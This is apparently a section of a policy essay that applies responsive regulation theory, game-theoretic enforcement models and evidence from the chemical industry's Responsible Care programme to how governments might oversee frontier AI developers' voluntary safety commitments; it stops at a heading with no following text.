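# Matching the intensity of AI regulation to the industry's structure

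## Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid

Responsive regulation is a theory of how public authorities should oversee business. A regulator who follows it starts with persuasion, becomes more intrusive when firms do not cooperate, and eases off when they do. The theory also holds that the form of regulation should suit the structure of the industry. Tax offices, food inspectors, aviation authorities and medicines regulators have adopted it, especially in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

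The name comes from *Responsive Regulation*, a book by Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) wanted to get past a stale debate between supporters of strong state control and supporters of deregulation. They start from the claim that different industry structures suit different degrees and forms of regulation, though regulation can itself change the number of firms in a market. A regulator should also consider what firms and the people inside them want, and how well the industry's private rules are working. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the best strategy depends on context, history and regulatory culture, so they offer no universal programme.

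The theory of responsive regulation was based on cases from nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, decades before anyone had to decide how to oversee advanced AI. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such frameworks were originally voluntary, and in that form they are self-regulation, the mildest regime in the theory. If the theory is right, how far governments should go beyond self-regulation depends on the developers' conduct and the structure of their industry. For AI, the relevant structural features are market concentration (how much of the output comes from a few firms), network position (how many other firms depend on a firm, and how hard it would be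 to replace) and observability (how likely an outsider is to detect a breach or a danger, and how reliable the signals are).

### Punish or persuade

Before 1992, scholars and regulators had argued for years about why companies obey the law. One camp thought that only tough sanctions work, while the other, which included most working regulators, trusted persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that either policy fails if a regulator follows it consistently. A firm that cares only about money will exploit a regulator who only persuades, but managers who want to do right will resent a regulator who treats them as crooks, and may stop policing themselves. Punishment also takes up inspectors' time, because mine inspectors who prosecute by habit spend their days in court instead of inspecting mines. It also encourages firms to look for loopholes while keeping to the letter of the rules, and the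 state responds by writing more rules.

The evidence for mixed motives came largely from Braithwaite's fieldwork. In places where the authorities never prosecuted nursing homes, profit-making homes still agreed to costly improvements when inspectors asked. Some homes refused to restrain any resident, although restraints save staff hours, while homes in Nevada restrained 77 percent of their residents in 1986. The same manager could be caring one day and calculating the next. Much of this evidence consists of business people's own accounts of their motives, which are weak evidence alone, but the fieldworkers also watched inspections and talked with residents and inspectors.

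Chester Bowles, who worked in the United States' wartime price-control office, estimated that about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and about 5 percent would try to evade it. He thought the other 75 percent would probably comply, provided the threat of punishing the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These figures are an administrator's impressions, not measurements, but they illustrate why regulators need both persuasion and punishment, since persuading the 75 percent depends on being able to punish the 5 percent.

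A regulator usually cannot tell in advance which kind of firm it faces. Starting gently and escalating avoids this problem, because the firm's response shows which kind it is.

### The two pyramids

Ayres and Braithwaite drew two pyramids to illustrate this idea. One, the sanctions pyramid, shows the range of penalties for a single firm. At its base, an inspector points out a problem and tries to persuade the firm to fix it. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks civil fines, and then criminal prosecution. A firm that still does not comply faces a plant shutdown or a temporary suspension of its licence, and at the top it loses the licence permanently. The area of each layer represents the share of enforcement activity that takes place there, so most cases should end at the base.

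The sanctions near the top of the pyramid incapacitate offenders as well as punish them. A fine works on a firm that weighs costs, and bad publicity works on one that values its reputation, but neither stops an owner who no longer cares about money or reputation. Some inspectors told Braithwaite's team about proprietors who resented taking orders from the government so much that they let it close their nursing homes. The law needs a sanction that removes such people's ability to do harm, however they respond to it.

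The specific rungs of the pyramid matter less than the gradual escalation. Ayres and Braithwaite thought their example might suit workplace safety or pollution control but not banking. Scott's *The regulatory state and beyond* describes a later example, Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007, under which the regulator can move from advice and warnings to compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payment notices before it reaches criminal prosecution.

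Escalating enforcement gradually also removes a reward for stalling. If enforcement is a negotiation, a rational firm will delay complying even when compliance is cheap, because delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. Rising penalties and more frequent inspections can cancel that gain. The regulator should also move back down the pyramid, returning to a cooperative approach once a firm reforms.

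The strategy pyramid applies to a whole industry and its rungs are regimes:

- **Self-regulation.** Firms or their association write and apply the rules, with no legal duty behind them.
- **Enforced self-regulation.** Each firm writes its own rules, and a public authority approves them and punishes breaches.
- **Command regulation with discretionary punishment.** The state writes the rules, and officials decide case by case whether to punish.
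- **Command regulation with nondiscretionary punishment.** The rules are fixed and punishment follows automatically.

Ayres and Braithwaite compare the top rung to an army burning the bridges behind it, because the state makes its threat believable by giving up the power to relent. The drawback is that regulation becomes more rigid and more adversarial with each step up. These rungs, too, are only an example. Another industry might go from self-regulation to negative licensing (anyone may trade until the authority bars them), then to positive licensing (nobody may trade without permission), then to taxes on harm.

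Unlike a threat to fine one company, a threat to move a whole industry up a level of the enforcement pyramid affects well-behaved firms as well as offenders. This gives an industry association a reason to discipline members who would free-ride on others' good conduct. Bluffing is also easier, because firms find the odds of new legislation harder to judge than the odds of a fine.

### A high peak and missing rungs

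The book's boldest claim is that a regulator with harsher ultimate sanctions will use harsh sanctions less. If the area of the sanctions pyramid represents all regulated firms, raising the peak makes the top thinner and the base broader, because more firms settle early when they can see that resistance leads to severe sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite call such an agency a "benign big gun". They predict cooperative regulation where an agency plays tit-for-tat (answering cooperation with cooperation and cheating with punishment), has a full range of escalating sanctions and regulatory regimes, and can ultimately impose a formidable sanction.

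They support this with an earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. One cluster of agencies had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig, and drug regulators could block the sale of a product that had cost a fortune to develop. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could take away a broadcaster's licence, but commentators described it as regulating by raised eyebrows.

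The study found an association between strong powers and a soft approach, but it did not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. An unused power can mean that the threat is working or that everyone knows the regulator will never carry it out.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe this second possibility themselves. Many agencies have no effective power except to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that no government will accept it except for the most extraordinary offences, and stations know this. The result is a sanction gap, in which a regulator has little leverage over ordinary breaches because its only strong power is too drastic to use. Very severe laws can therefore produce very weak regulation, much as juries acquit when they think a mandatory sentence is excessive. This is awkward for the theory, which also uses broadcasting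 as an example of a power so great that the regulator need not use it.

A diagram in the book illustrates the problem of having too few penalties. It shows five offences, A to E, in rising order of seriousness, under a law with only two penalties, which the public thinks right for C and D. A and B go unpunished because either penalty would seem excessive. E draws a penalty that everyone thinks too light, so a firm willing to go that far may profit from it. The remedy is to add three sanctions, two milder and one harsher. Adding only the harsher one would deal with E but leave A and B unpunished.

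Scott calls an enforcement ladder with a wide gap between warnings and the next sanction a "broken pyramid", and suspects that it may be worse than having no formal sanctions at all. Regulators with no formal powers at least improvise. Britain's prisons inspectorate and National Audit Office could not penalise the public bodies they oversaw, so they advised them, warned them, and finally let the press shame them.

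Bluffing can fill some of the gap for a while. Keith Hawkins found that British water-pollution inspectors presented prosecution as an inevitable and humiliating end, even though the fines courts imposed were tiny. A single determined litigant can expose such a bluff, and so can the agency itself. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal complained that defects in the law had made it a toothless tiger.

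### Tit-for-tat as a repeated game

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) presents a mathematical model related to the pyramid. It treats inspection as a prisoner's dilemma in which the firm chooses whether to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses whether to be flexible or strict. Whatever the other side does, the firm does better by evading and the regulator does better by being strict, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if the firm had complied and the regulator had been flexible.

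The table shows the firm's payoffs in a common textbook version of the game and in Scholz's pollution example. Scholz based two of the example's outcomes on California cases, one cooperative and one litigious, using rough figures. The other two outcomes are hypothetical.

| Firm | Regulator | Firm's payoff (textbook) | Firm's yearly cost (Scholz) | Pollution cut (Scholz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evades | Flexible | 5 | $1 million | 50 tons |
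| Complies | Flexible | 3 | $2 million | 100 tons |
| Evades | Strict | 1 | $3 million | 75 tons |
| Complies | Strict | 0 | $4 million | 125 tons |

If the two sides meet only once, the firm evades because that gives it a higher payoff whatever the regulator does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The regulator is strict for a similar reason. The result is the outcome in the third row, although both would prefer the one in the second.

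A regulator and a firm can come to cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator starts out flexible and then copies the firm's last move, so it is strict after an evasion and flexible again after compliance. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984), on which Scholz builds, reports that this simple rule did remarkably well in computer tournaments against strategies submitted by game theorists. A player using it never cheats first, retaliates at once, and forgives just as quickly. Opponents can also recognise the rule easily, which helps when a regulator is trying to teach firms to comply.

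Whether tit-for-tat works on a given firm depends on how much the firm values future payoffs. The discount factor, *w*, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It combines the firm's ordinary discounting of future money with the chance that there will be a next round. With the textbook payoffs, a firm that always complies against tit-for-tat gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A firm that always evades gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Always complying is at least as good as always evading when *w* is at least 1/2.

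The firm can also cheat by alternating between evasion and compliance. It evades and gets 5, then complies and gets 0 while the regulator is still being strict, then evades again as soon as the regulator has forgiven it. This strategy is worth 5/(1 − *w*²). Steady compliance matches it only if 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, so *w* must be at least 2/3. Axelrod had proved that if neither of these two forms of cheating beats compliance against tit-for-tat, nothing else does. Scholz extended the result to firms that have already cheated and are reconsidering, and with these payoffs the threshold stays at 2/3.

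In Scholz's pollution example, the threshold for the discount factor is lower, at 0.5. Scholz took the cost of capital for an average industrial company to be about 20 percent a year, which gives a discount factor of roughly 0.8, comfortably above the threshold in both cases. But that assumes the regulator learns within a year what the firm has done. If it takes two years, the relevant factor falls to 0.64, which is still above the threshold in the pollution example but just below it with the textbook numbers, even though the firm's motives and the sanction haven't changed. If the regulator never finds out, the firm has every incentive to cheat.

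Having too few inspectors has a similar effect. Scholz reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, had 1,515 sites per inspector, while the food processing and storage division of the Food and Drug Administration had 77. OSHA had a reputation for being more punitive. Tit-for-tat requires a history between inspector and firm, which an inspector can hardly build up across so many sites and kinds of industry.

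Scholz's model also qualifies the claim about high peaks. In a worked example where the bar stood at 0.67, penalties that fell more lightly on cooperative firms lowered it to 0.24. That result depended on the gap between how the cooperative firm and the evasive firm fared, not on the overall level of the penalties. Heavier penalties therefore help only to the extent that they fall on evasive firms. Rewards did about as well. Letting cooperative firms meet the goal by methods 10 percent cheaper lowered the bar to 0.23. Demanding too much raised it. When compliance cost only $150 more, on a base of $9,400, the bar rose to 0.92, which few firms would clear.

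The regulator can also undermine cooperation by spending the savings from it on ever closer scrutiny of the firms that cooperated. This would leave those firms worse off than before, and if they act together, they may all go back to evasion.

### When there is no next round

Some encounters with a regulator happen only once. Ayres and Braithwaite mention customs offences committed in a foreign country and many kinds of fraud. A profit-seeking firm with no future dealings to protect will cheat a regulator who merely persuades. Only the penalty it expects for that one breach can deter it.

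Let G be what the firm gains from the breach, p the chance that the regulator detects it, and S the sanction that follows. The firm complies when its gain is no larger than the expected penalty:

**G ≤ pS**

Suppose a firm would save $50 million by skipping a required test and has a one in ten chance of being caught. The sanction must then be at least $500 million to deter it. If the law caps fines at $10 million, even certain detection will not be enough. Making compliance cheaper reduces the gain from evasion, inspectors and whistleblowers raise the chance of detection, and legislators can raise the sanction. Tightening a standard increases the gain from evasion, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite, following the economists, accept that beyond some point a stricter rule reduces compliance and may leave the environment worse off.

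S must be the sanction the firm expects if caught, which may be much lighter than the heaviest one in the statute. Defined this way, S quantifies the sanction gap. If a regulator can revoke a licence worth $10 billion but would do so for only one in every thousand breaches it detects, the expected sanction is $10 million. A $100 million fine that the regulator would impose half the time gives an expected sanction of $50 million, five times as much, although the fine is a hundredth of the licence's value.

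The inequality describes a calculating, risk-neutral firm. The nursing homes Braithwaite studied often complied even when pS was close to zero, while the stubborn proprietors did not comply even when it was large. S should also include more than money. When Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at companies that had been through public scandals, they found that the executives cared deeply about their reputation even where the scandal had not seriously damaged profits. With those allowances, the inequality is a fair test of whether firms would still comply with a rule if they no longer had the goodwill to do so voluntarily.

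### What the tests found

Regulators adopted the theory faster than researchers tested it. In *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite (2015) list dozens of authorities that use some part of it, including the Australian Taxation Office and the Dutch food safety authority. They did not evaluate whether any of these applications worked, and they warn that it is hard to know whether an agency practises the principles or merely endorses them.

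*Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) measured how firms perceived an enforcement agency's reactions and counter-reactions during investigation and enforcement. It found little sign that tit-for-tat happened. Where it did, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed what firms did, and none that it changed their attitudes. A version closer to restorative justice, in which the regulator and the offender try to repair the harm and the relationship, had clearer effects on attitudes and none on behaviour.

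This could mean that the theory failed or that it wasn't tried. Another analysis by Parker and Nielsen gives some support to the second reading. They found that Australian businesses' view of the national competition regulator as a deterrent threat had some influence on how they managed compliance. Seeing the regulator as both strong and fair improved both their compliance management and their attitudes. But only a minority of firms saw it as responsive. If firms rarely see agencies the way the theory requires, that is a practical objection to the theory, even if the results are good in the exceptional cases.

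The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis that pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. It compares laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspection, and combinations of these. Among the single interventions, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations consistently deterred both companies and the individuals in them. The review names responsive regulation as one strategy that fits this finding.

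The finding that several tools work better than one fits the enforcement pyramid loosely. It supports having a ladder of tools, but it does not show that a regulator should start at the bottom and climb. In an evidence map, 3ie, an organisation that appraises evaluations of public policy, rates its confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as "Low". It rates an earlier review by much the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), as "High".

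Braithwaite's reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), accepts the conclusions as credible within the considerable limits of the data. It also concedes the main point, that future research still has to establish which mixture to use and exactly how to combine punishment with persuasion. But Braithwaite objects to judging policies by the number of corporate crimes, because policymakers want fewer deaths at work and fewer financial crises, and crime counts are a poor substitute for either. On this view, studies that link inspections to lower injury rates should count as evidence even though they do not measure crime. That seems right, and it would strengthen the case for inspection, but it would not settle the order of the pyramid's levels.

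*Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* (Gezelius, 2019) proposes that tit-for-tat is most likely to succeed where the law matches local morality, meaning that people support what the rule requires, accept the authority of whoever made it, and agree with how the law assigns blame. The paper bases this hypothesis on earlier fieldwork rather than a new test. If it is correct, punishing companies for breaking a rule their industry considers pointless will teach the industry very little.

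### Objections to climbing the ladder

In the best-known critique, *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2007; revised for the *Modern Law Review*, 2008) keep the pyramid but argue that it covers too little of a regulator's work. They begin with the practical problems of escalation. Where a risk may be catastrophic, working up from the bottom is too dangerous, and a regulator may have to start near the top. De-escalating is also hard, because punishment damages the relationship on which persuasion depends. The constant threat of tougher sanctions can also prevent compliance at the base from being truly voluntary.

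Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated this last point and proposed keeping the threat in the background, where honest firms hardly notice it. They cite psychological research, much of it on children and students, in which heavy-handed rewards and surveillance weakened people's later motivation. But a regulator may not be able to keep the threat of revoking a licence in the background during a dispute with a large company.

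Baldwin and Black also doubt that real firms respond to regulators as much as firms in the game do. Competition and the sector's culture often influence a company more than its regulator does. If an agency already knows that a problem comes mainly from firms that ignore advice, starting with advice wastes time and money, and the agency would do better to use stronger measures against those firms from the start. Whether this works depends largely on how cheaply the agency can identify them. Ayres and Braithwaite are wary of sorting firms this way, because a regulator that wrongly labels a firm incorrigible may make it so.

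Their deepest objection is that the pyramid guides an inspector's response to a breach but offers little help in finding one. Baldwin and Black studied enforcement for Britain's environment department, and sea fishing was the hard case. Boats move about, landing sites are scattered along the coast, and inspectors can reach only a tiny share of either. The quota system relied heavily on fishermen to report their own catches, and they under-reported extensively. Official auditors concluded that nobody could determine the number of undetected breaches. An agency in that position does not know p in the one-shot condition, and it can neither escalate against the right firms nor judge whether escalation works.

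Baldwin and Black argue that regulators should respond to five things besides a firm's compliance record: how the firm operates and thinks, the wider institutions around the regime, the different logics of the available tools, the regime's own performance, and changes in any of these. The list is hard to fault, but it asks a great deal of an overstretched agency. Baldwin and Black admit this, but argue that the alternative is expensive and leaves regulators guessing.

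Lawyers also worry that two firms that commit the same breach may get different treatment because one was more contrite, when equal treatment is a basic requirement of the rule of law. Broad discretion is also opaque, and it invites capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. To address unequal treatment and opacity, Scott would make agencies publish their enforcement policies and practices, so that firms can at least predict how an agency will use its discretion. Ayres and Braithwaite insist on appeals to independent courts and legal limits on the maximum sanction. They would also include outside groups in the process, an arrangement they call tripartism.

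In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) sees the pyramid's success as a problem. The pyramid has drawn far more attention than the rest of the theory, even though gradual escalation has proved hard to carry out. Mascini suggests that practitioners like it because it gives a theoretical justification for the professional autonomy they already want, and that scholars like it because it turns the regulation of capitalist economies into a technical matter. The political questions that concerned Ayres and Braithwaite have faded from view. Braithwaite's later work moves away from the image of a ladder. It treats listening to the people involved as more fundamental than the pyramid, and adds a second pyramid, of supports for firms that do well, alongside the sanctions.

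Mascini's complaint applies to industry structure too. The studies by Nielsen and Parker and by Schell-Busey and colleagues concern companies and the people who run them. Neither compares industries with different structures or follows a whole industry from one regime to another, so the evidence for the book's opening claim has to come from the histories of particular industries.

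## When an industry can police itself

Self-regulation is the base of the strategy pyramid. Scholars who think it can work usually have three conditions in mind: the firms share a reputation, so one firm's disaster hurts the rest; they can punish members who cheat; and the government is likely to legislate if self-regulation fails.

Firms share a reputation when outsiders cannot tell the careful ones from the careless. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* gives examples from the stock market. A drug recall by one company cut the value of 50 rivals' shares by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Such losses give companies a reason to care how their competitors behave. According to Nash, American trade associations have regulated their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public and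 the government already saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

### Why firms free-ride

A shared reputation makes each firm want the others to behave well, but it may not make good behaviour profitable for the firm itself. Suppose ten firms of equal size can each spend $4 million a year on safety. Each firm that does so improves the industry's reputation, and that improvement is worth $1 million a year to each of the ten firms, including itself. The table shows what one firm gains or loses in a year.

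| | This firm spends | This firm does not spend |
|---|---|---|
| All nine others spend | gains $6 million | gains $9 million |
| None of the others spends | loses $3 million | gains nothing |

Whatever the others do, the firm is $3 million better off if it spends nothing. Its $4 million would buy $10 million of benefit, but $9 million of that would go to its competitors. If all ten firms reason this way, none of them spends, and each misses the $6 million it would have gained if they had all paid. Economists call this free-riding. Scholz described the same dilemma with only two players, a firm and its inspector.

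A fine would solve the problem. If the association always catches cheats, any fine above $3 million makes spending the better choice. If it catches only half of them, the fine must exceed $6 million. But trade associations can seldom impose such fines. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that antitrust rules often restrict how far competitors may penalise one another for breaking a joint agreement. An association can expel a member, but firms can get many of the benefits of its lobbying without belonging, so an expelled firm may lose little.

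The threat of legislation is also weaker than it looks. Suppose Congress would pass a law costing each firm $10 million if the industry's record became bad enough. If one firm's cheating raises the chance of that law by 10 percentage points, the firm expects to lose $1 million, less than the $3 million it saves. Cheating would be unprofitable only if the firm believed it raised the chance by more than 30 points. The threat of a law can therefore give an industry a strong motive to announce a code but give each member only a weak motive to follow it.

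A large enough firm will pay even if nobody else does. If its size brings it half of the industry's benefit, it gets back $5 million for the $4 million it spends. King and Lenox think companies like Du Pont were in this position in the American chemical industry.

These sums hold only if the association can see who is cheating, and often it can't. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two problems that arise when it can't. Firms with poor records have the most to gain from the respectability of membership, so they are keen to join (adverse selection). Once they are members, they can do the paperwork without making the effort (moral hazard). King and Lenox add that a code can make all members look alike, so outsiders find it harder to see which firms deserve pressure.

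Other scholars believe that an association can get its members to follow a code without formal penalties. Chief executives whose companies lag behind will feel embarrassed in front of their peers, even in a closed meeting. Managers may come to accept the code's values as their own. Firms also learn cheaper and better methods from one another, and will adopt the ones that save money without being threatened. If informal pressure is enough, firms that join a code should improve faster than firms that stay out. If members free-ride instead, they should do no better than outsiders, and perhaps worse.

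### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry offers an unusually good test of self-regulation, because government data cover both the firms that joined its code and those that did not. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and another leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. By 1990, 14 percent of the American public had a favourable view of the industry, down from 30 percent ten years earlier. The industry's polls showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

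The Chemical Manufacturers Association, since renamed the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. Members ratified it in October 1989. Its six codes prescribed more than 100 management practices rather than specific results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste without giving a figure, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it never expelled any.

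Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, called 192 plants participating in Responsible Care and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, also found that Responsible Care suffered from collective action problems, and argued that a tripartite scheme would regulate the industry more effectively.

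The programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. But an industry can protect its reputation without making its plants cleaner. King and Lenox observe that overfishing hurts the fishermen themselves, while pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its image, which an association can work on directly.

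To find out whether the plants became cleaner, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those firms took part in Responsible Care, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by the difference:

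**relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions**

Members had dirtier plants than non-members of the same size and type, and they cleaned up more slowly. The difference in speed was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared members with non-members, but not when they allowed for fixed differences between firms, partly because that method relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They are cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did no good. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it.

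Comparing members with non-members can be misleading. Perhaps firms joined because their pollution was hard to reduce, in which case we can learn little about the programme from their slow progress. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining by using influences on membership that came from outside a given plant. A company joins as a whole, so conditions at one plant can bring all its other plants into the programme. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it may be more inclined to join, and its plant in Louisiana then becomes a participant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

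A draft study covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found no significant effect on pollution per employee. Plausible effects ranged from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, so any benefit was likely to be small. The version published in 2013, with 3,278 plants, found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar non-members, at a time when the average plant was cutting its own by 4 percent a year. An estimate that changes this much between versions is sensitive to how researchers set up the analysis, so the 15.9 percent figure deserves some caution. Neither version, nor the earlier work by King and Lenox, supports the idea that the programme reduced pollution.

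The evidence on accidents is more favourable. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that oil and gas drillers copy Responsible Care, although nobody had yet tested whether it prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, tested this using data on 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that participation reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent, and reduced accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of the codes by 85.9 percent.

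The slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* explain the study's method. American law requires plants to cut emissions of certain hazardous air pollutants. A company that emits mostly those chemicals has to clean up anyway, so joining the pollution code costs it little extra. Its mix of emissions should therefore affect whether it joins, but not whether a pressure vessel explodes. The study counted only the 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

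The headline figure is probably too high. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 a year against 1.12. The model's 69 percent reduction depends on an estimate that they would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Given the members' actual rate, that is a reduction of roughly 30 percent. They value the averted losses at $180 million a year, so even the smaller reduction would be worth having.

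The benefit may also have been temporary. When Li and colleagues ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### What outside auditors added

In 1996 the association introduced a system in which companies reviewed one another, but the reviews were not audits and did not look for breaches of the law. From 2005 it required every member to be certified by an independent auditing firm and to renew the certification every three years. If the programme had failed because nobody checked on members, certification should have helped.

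Two studies compared changes after 2005 at members' plants with those at other chemical plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on emissions.

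The likely reason is that the auditors were certifying management systems rather than emissions. According to an earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), companies had to show they had a system for setting environmental goals and checking progress towards them. The programme set no emissions limit for plants, so a company could pass its audit and go on polluting as before.

These results do not prove that audits are useless. Government rules covered 13 percent of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 but 75 percent by 2002, which left the auditors less to add. Serious accidents are also so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

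The American Chemistry Council, an industry trade group, says that companies in Responsible Care cut their rates of recordable injury and illness by more than 24 percent between 2017 and 2024. Without a comparison with companies outside the programme, that figure is not enough to tell how much of the improvement the programme caused.

### Why accidents fell and pollution did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by who is harmed by accidents and who benefits from preventing them. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its own workers, and raises its insurance and legal costs. Much of the remedy is cheap, because accidents become less likely when senior managers focus on safety, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Responsible Care got managers to focus on safety by making chief executives sign annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings.

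Cutting toxic emissions, by contrast, often means redesigning a production process or installing expensive equipment, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Several of the chemicals in the federal register were not regulated, so a company might earn nothing by reducing them.

In the ten-firm example, a firm that spends $4 million on safety and prevents an explosion might instead get back $5 million, even without counting reputation. The firm then needs no sanction, and a code can help just by making it aware of the opportunity. Pollution control is closer to the original version, where the firm recovers $1 million, and Responsible Care had no fine to make up the difference.

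Where precautions pay for themselves, an industry can improve its conduct with little more than advice and peer pressure. Where they don't, firms that share a reputation may adopt a code without following it, and sanctions become much more important. King and Lenox conclude that the sanctions may have to come from "informed outsiders", who can investigate individual firms and have no stake in protecting them. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear operators' scheme, which a government regulator backed.

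### Voluntary promises by AI developers

Frontier developers have made voluntary promises since 2023. In July of that year seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies later joined them. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, to report publicly on what their models could do, and to protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

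*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on publicly available evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit, so some of the 11 may have had good security without disclosing it. Outsiders cannot tell those companies from ones that had done nothing, which is the smoke screen that King and Lenox describe.

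The study also cannot show whether the White House commitments changed what companies did. Responsible Care members could be compared with chemical companies outside the program, but nearly all the leading American AI developers signed the commitments, leaving few similar companies for comparison. A high score may reflect what a company would have done anyway.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to say in them which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Most of the best-known developers produced a framework, but several signatories had published nothing by the deadline, and they faced no penalty. Each company also set its own limits, much as each firm chose its own targets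 under the chemical codes, although a promise to stop development is far more demanding than anything in Responsible Care.

This kind of promise is also the hardest to keep under competition. Anthropic had pledged in its safety framework not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew that pledge early in 2026, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. This is the bottom row of the free-riding table, where one firm spends and the others do not. That firm bears the full cost of its restraint, and the public gets little of the safety it would get if every firm held back.

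Nine months later Anthropic did hold back, though on a smaller scale. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

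If that estimate is right, each week of delay at Anthropic slows AI progress worldwide by less than half a day. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be well off, but a delay at one company would be expected to slow the world less than the company, because competitors carry on and the company's own smaller-scale research continues. The delay is evidence against the numerical example's assumption that a firm is purely selfish, since Anthropic accepted a cost that no rule imposed. It does not show that other developers would do the same, or that Anthropic would accept a delay of a year.

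### The White House accord

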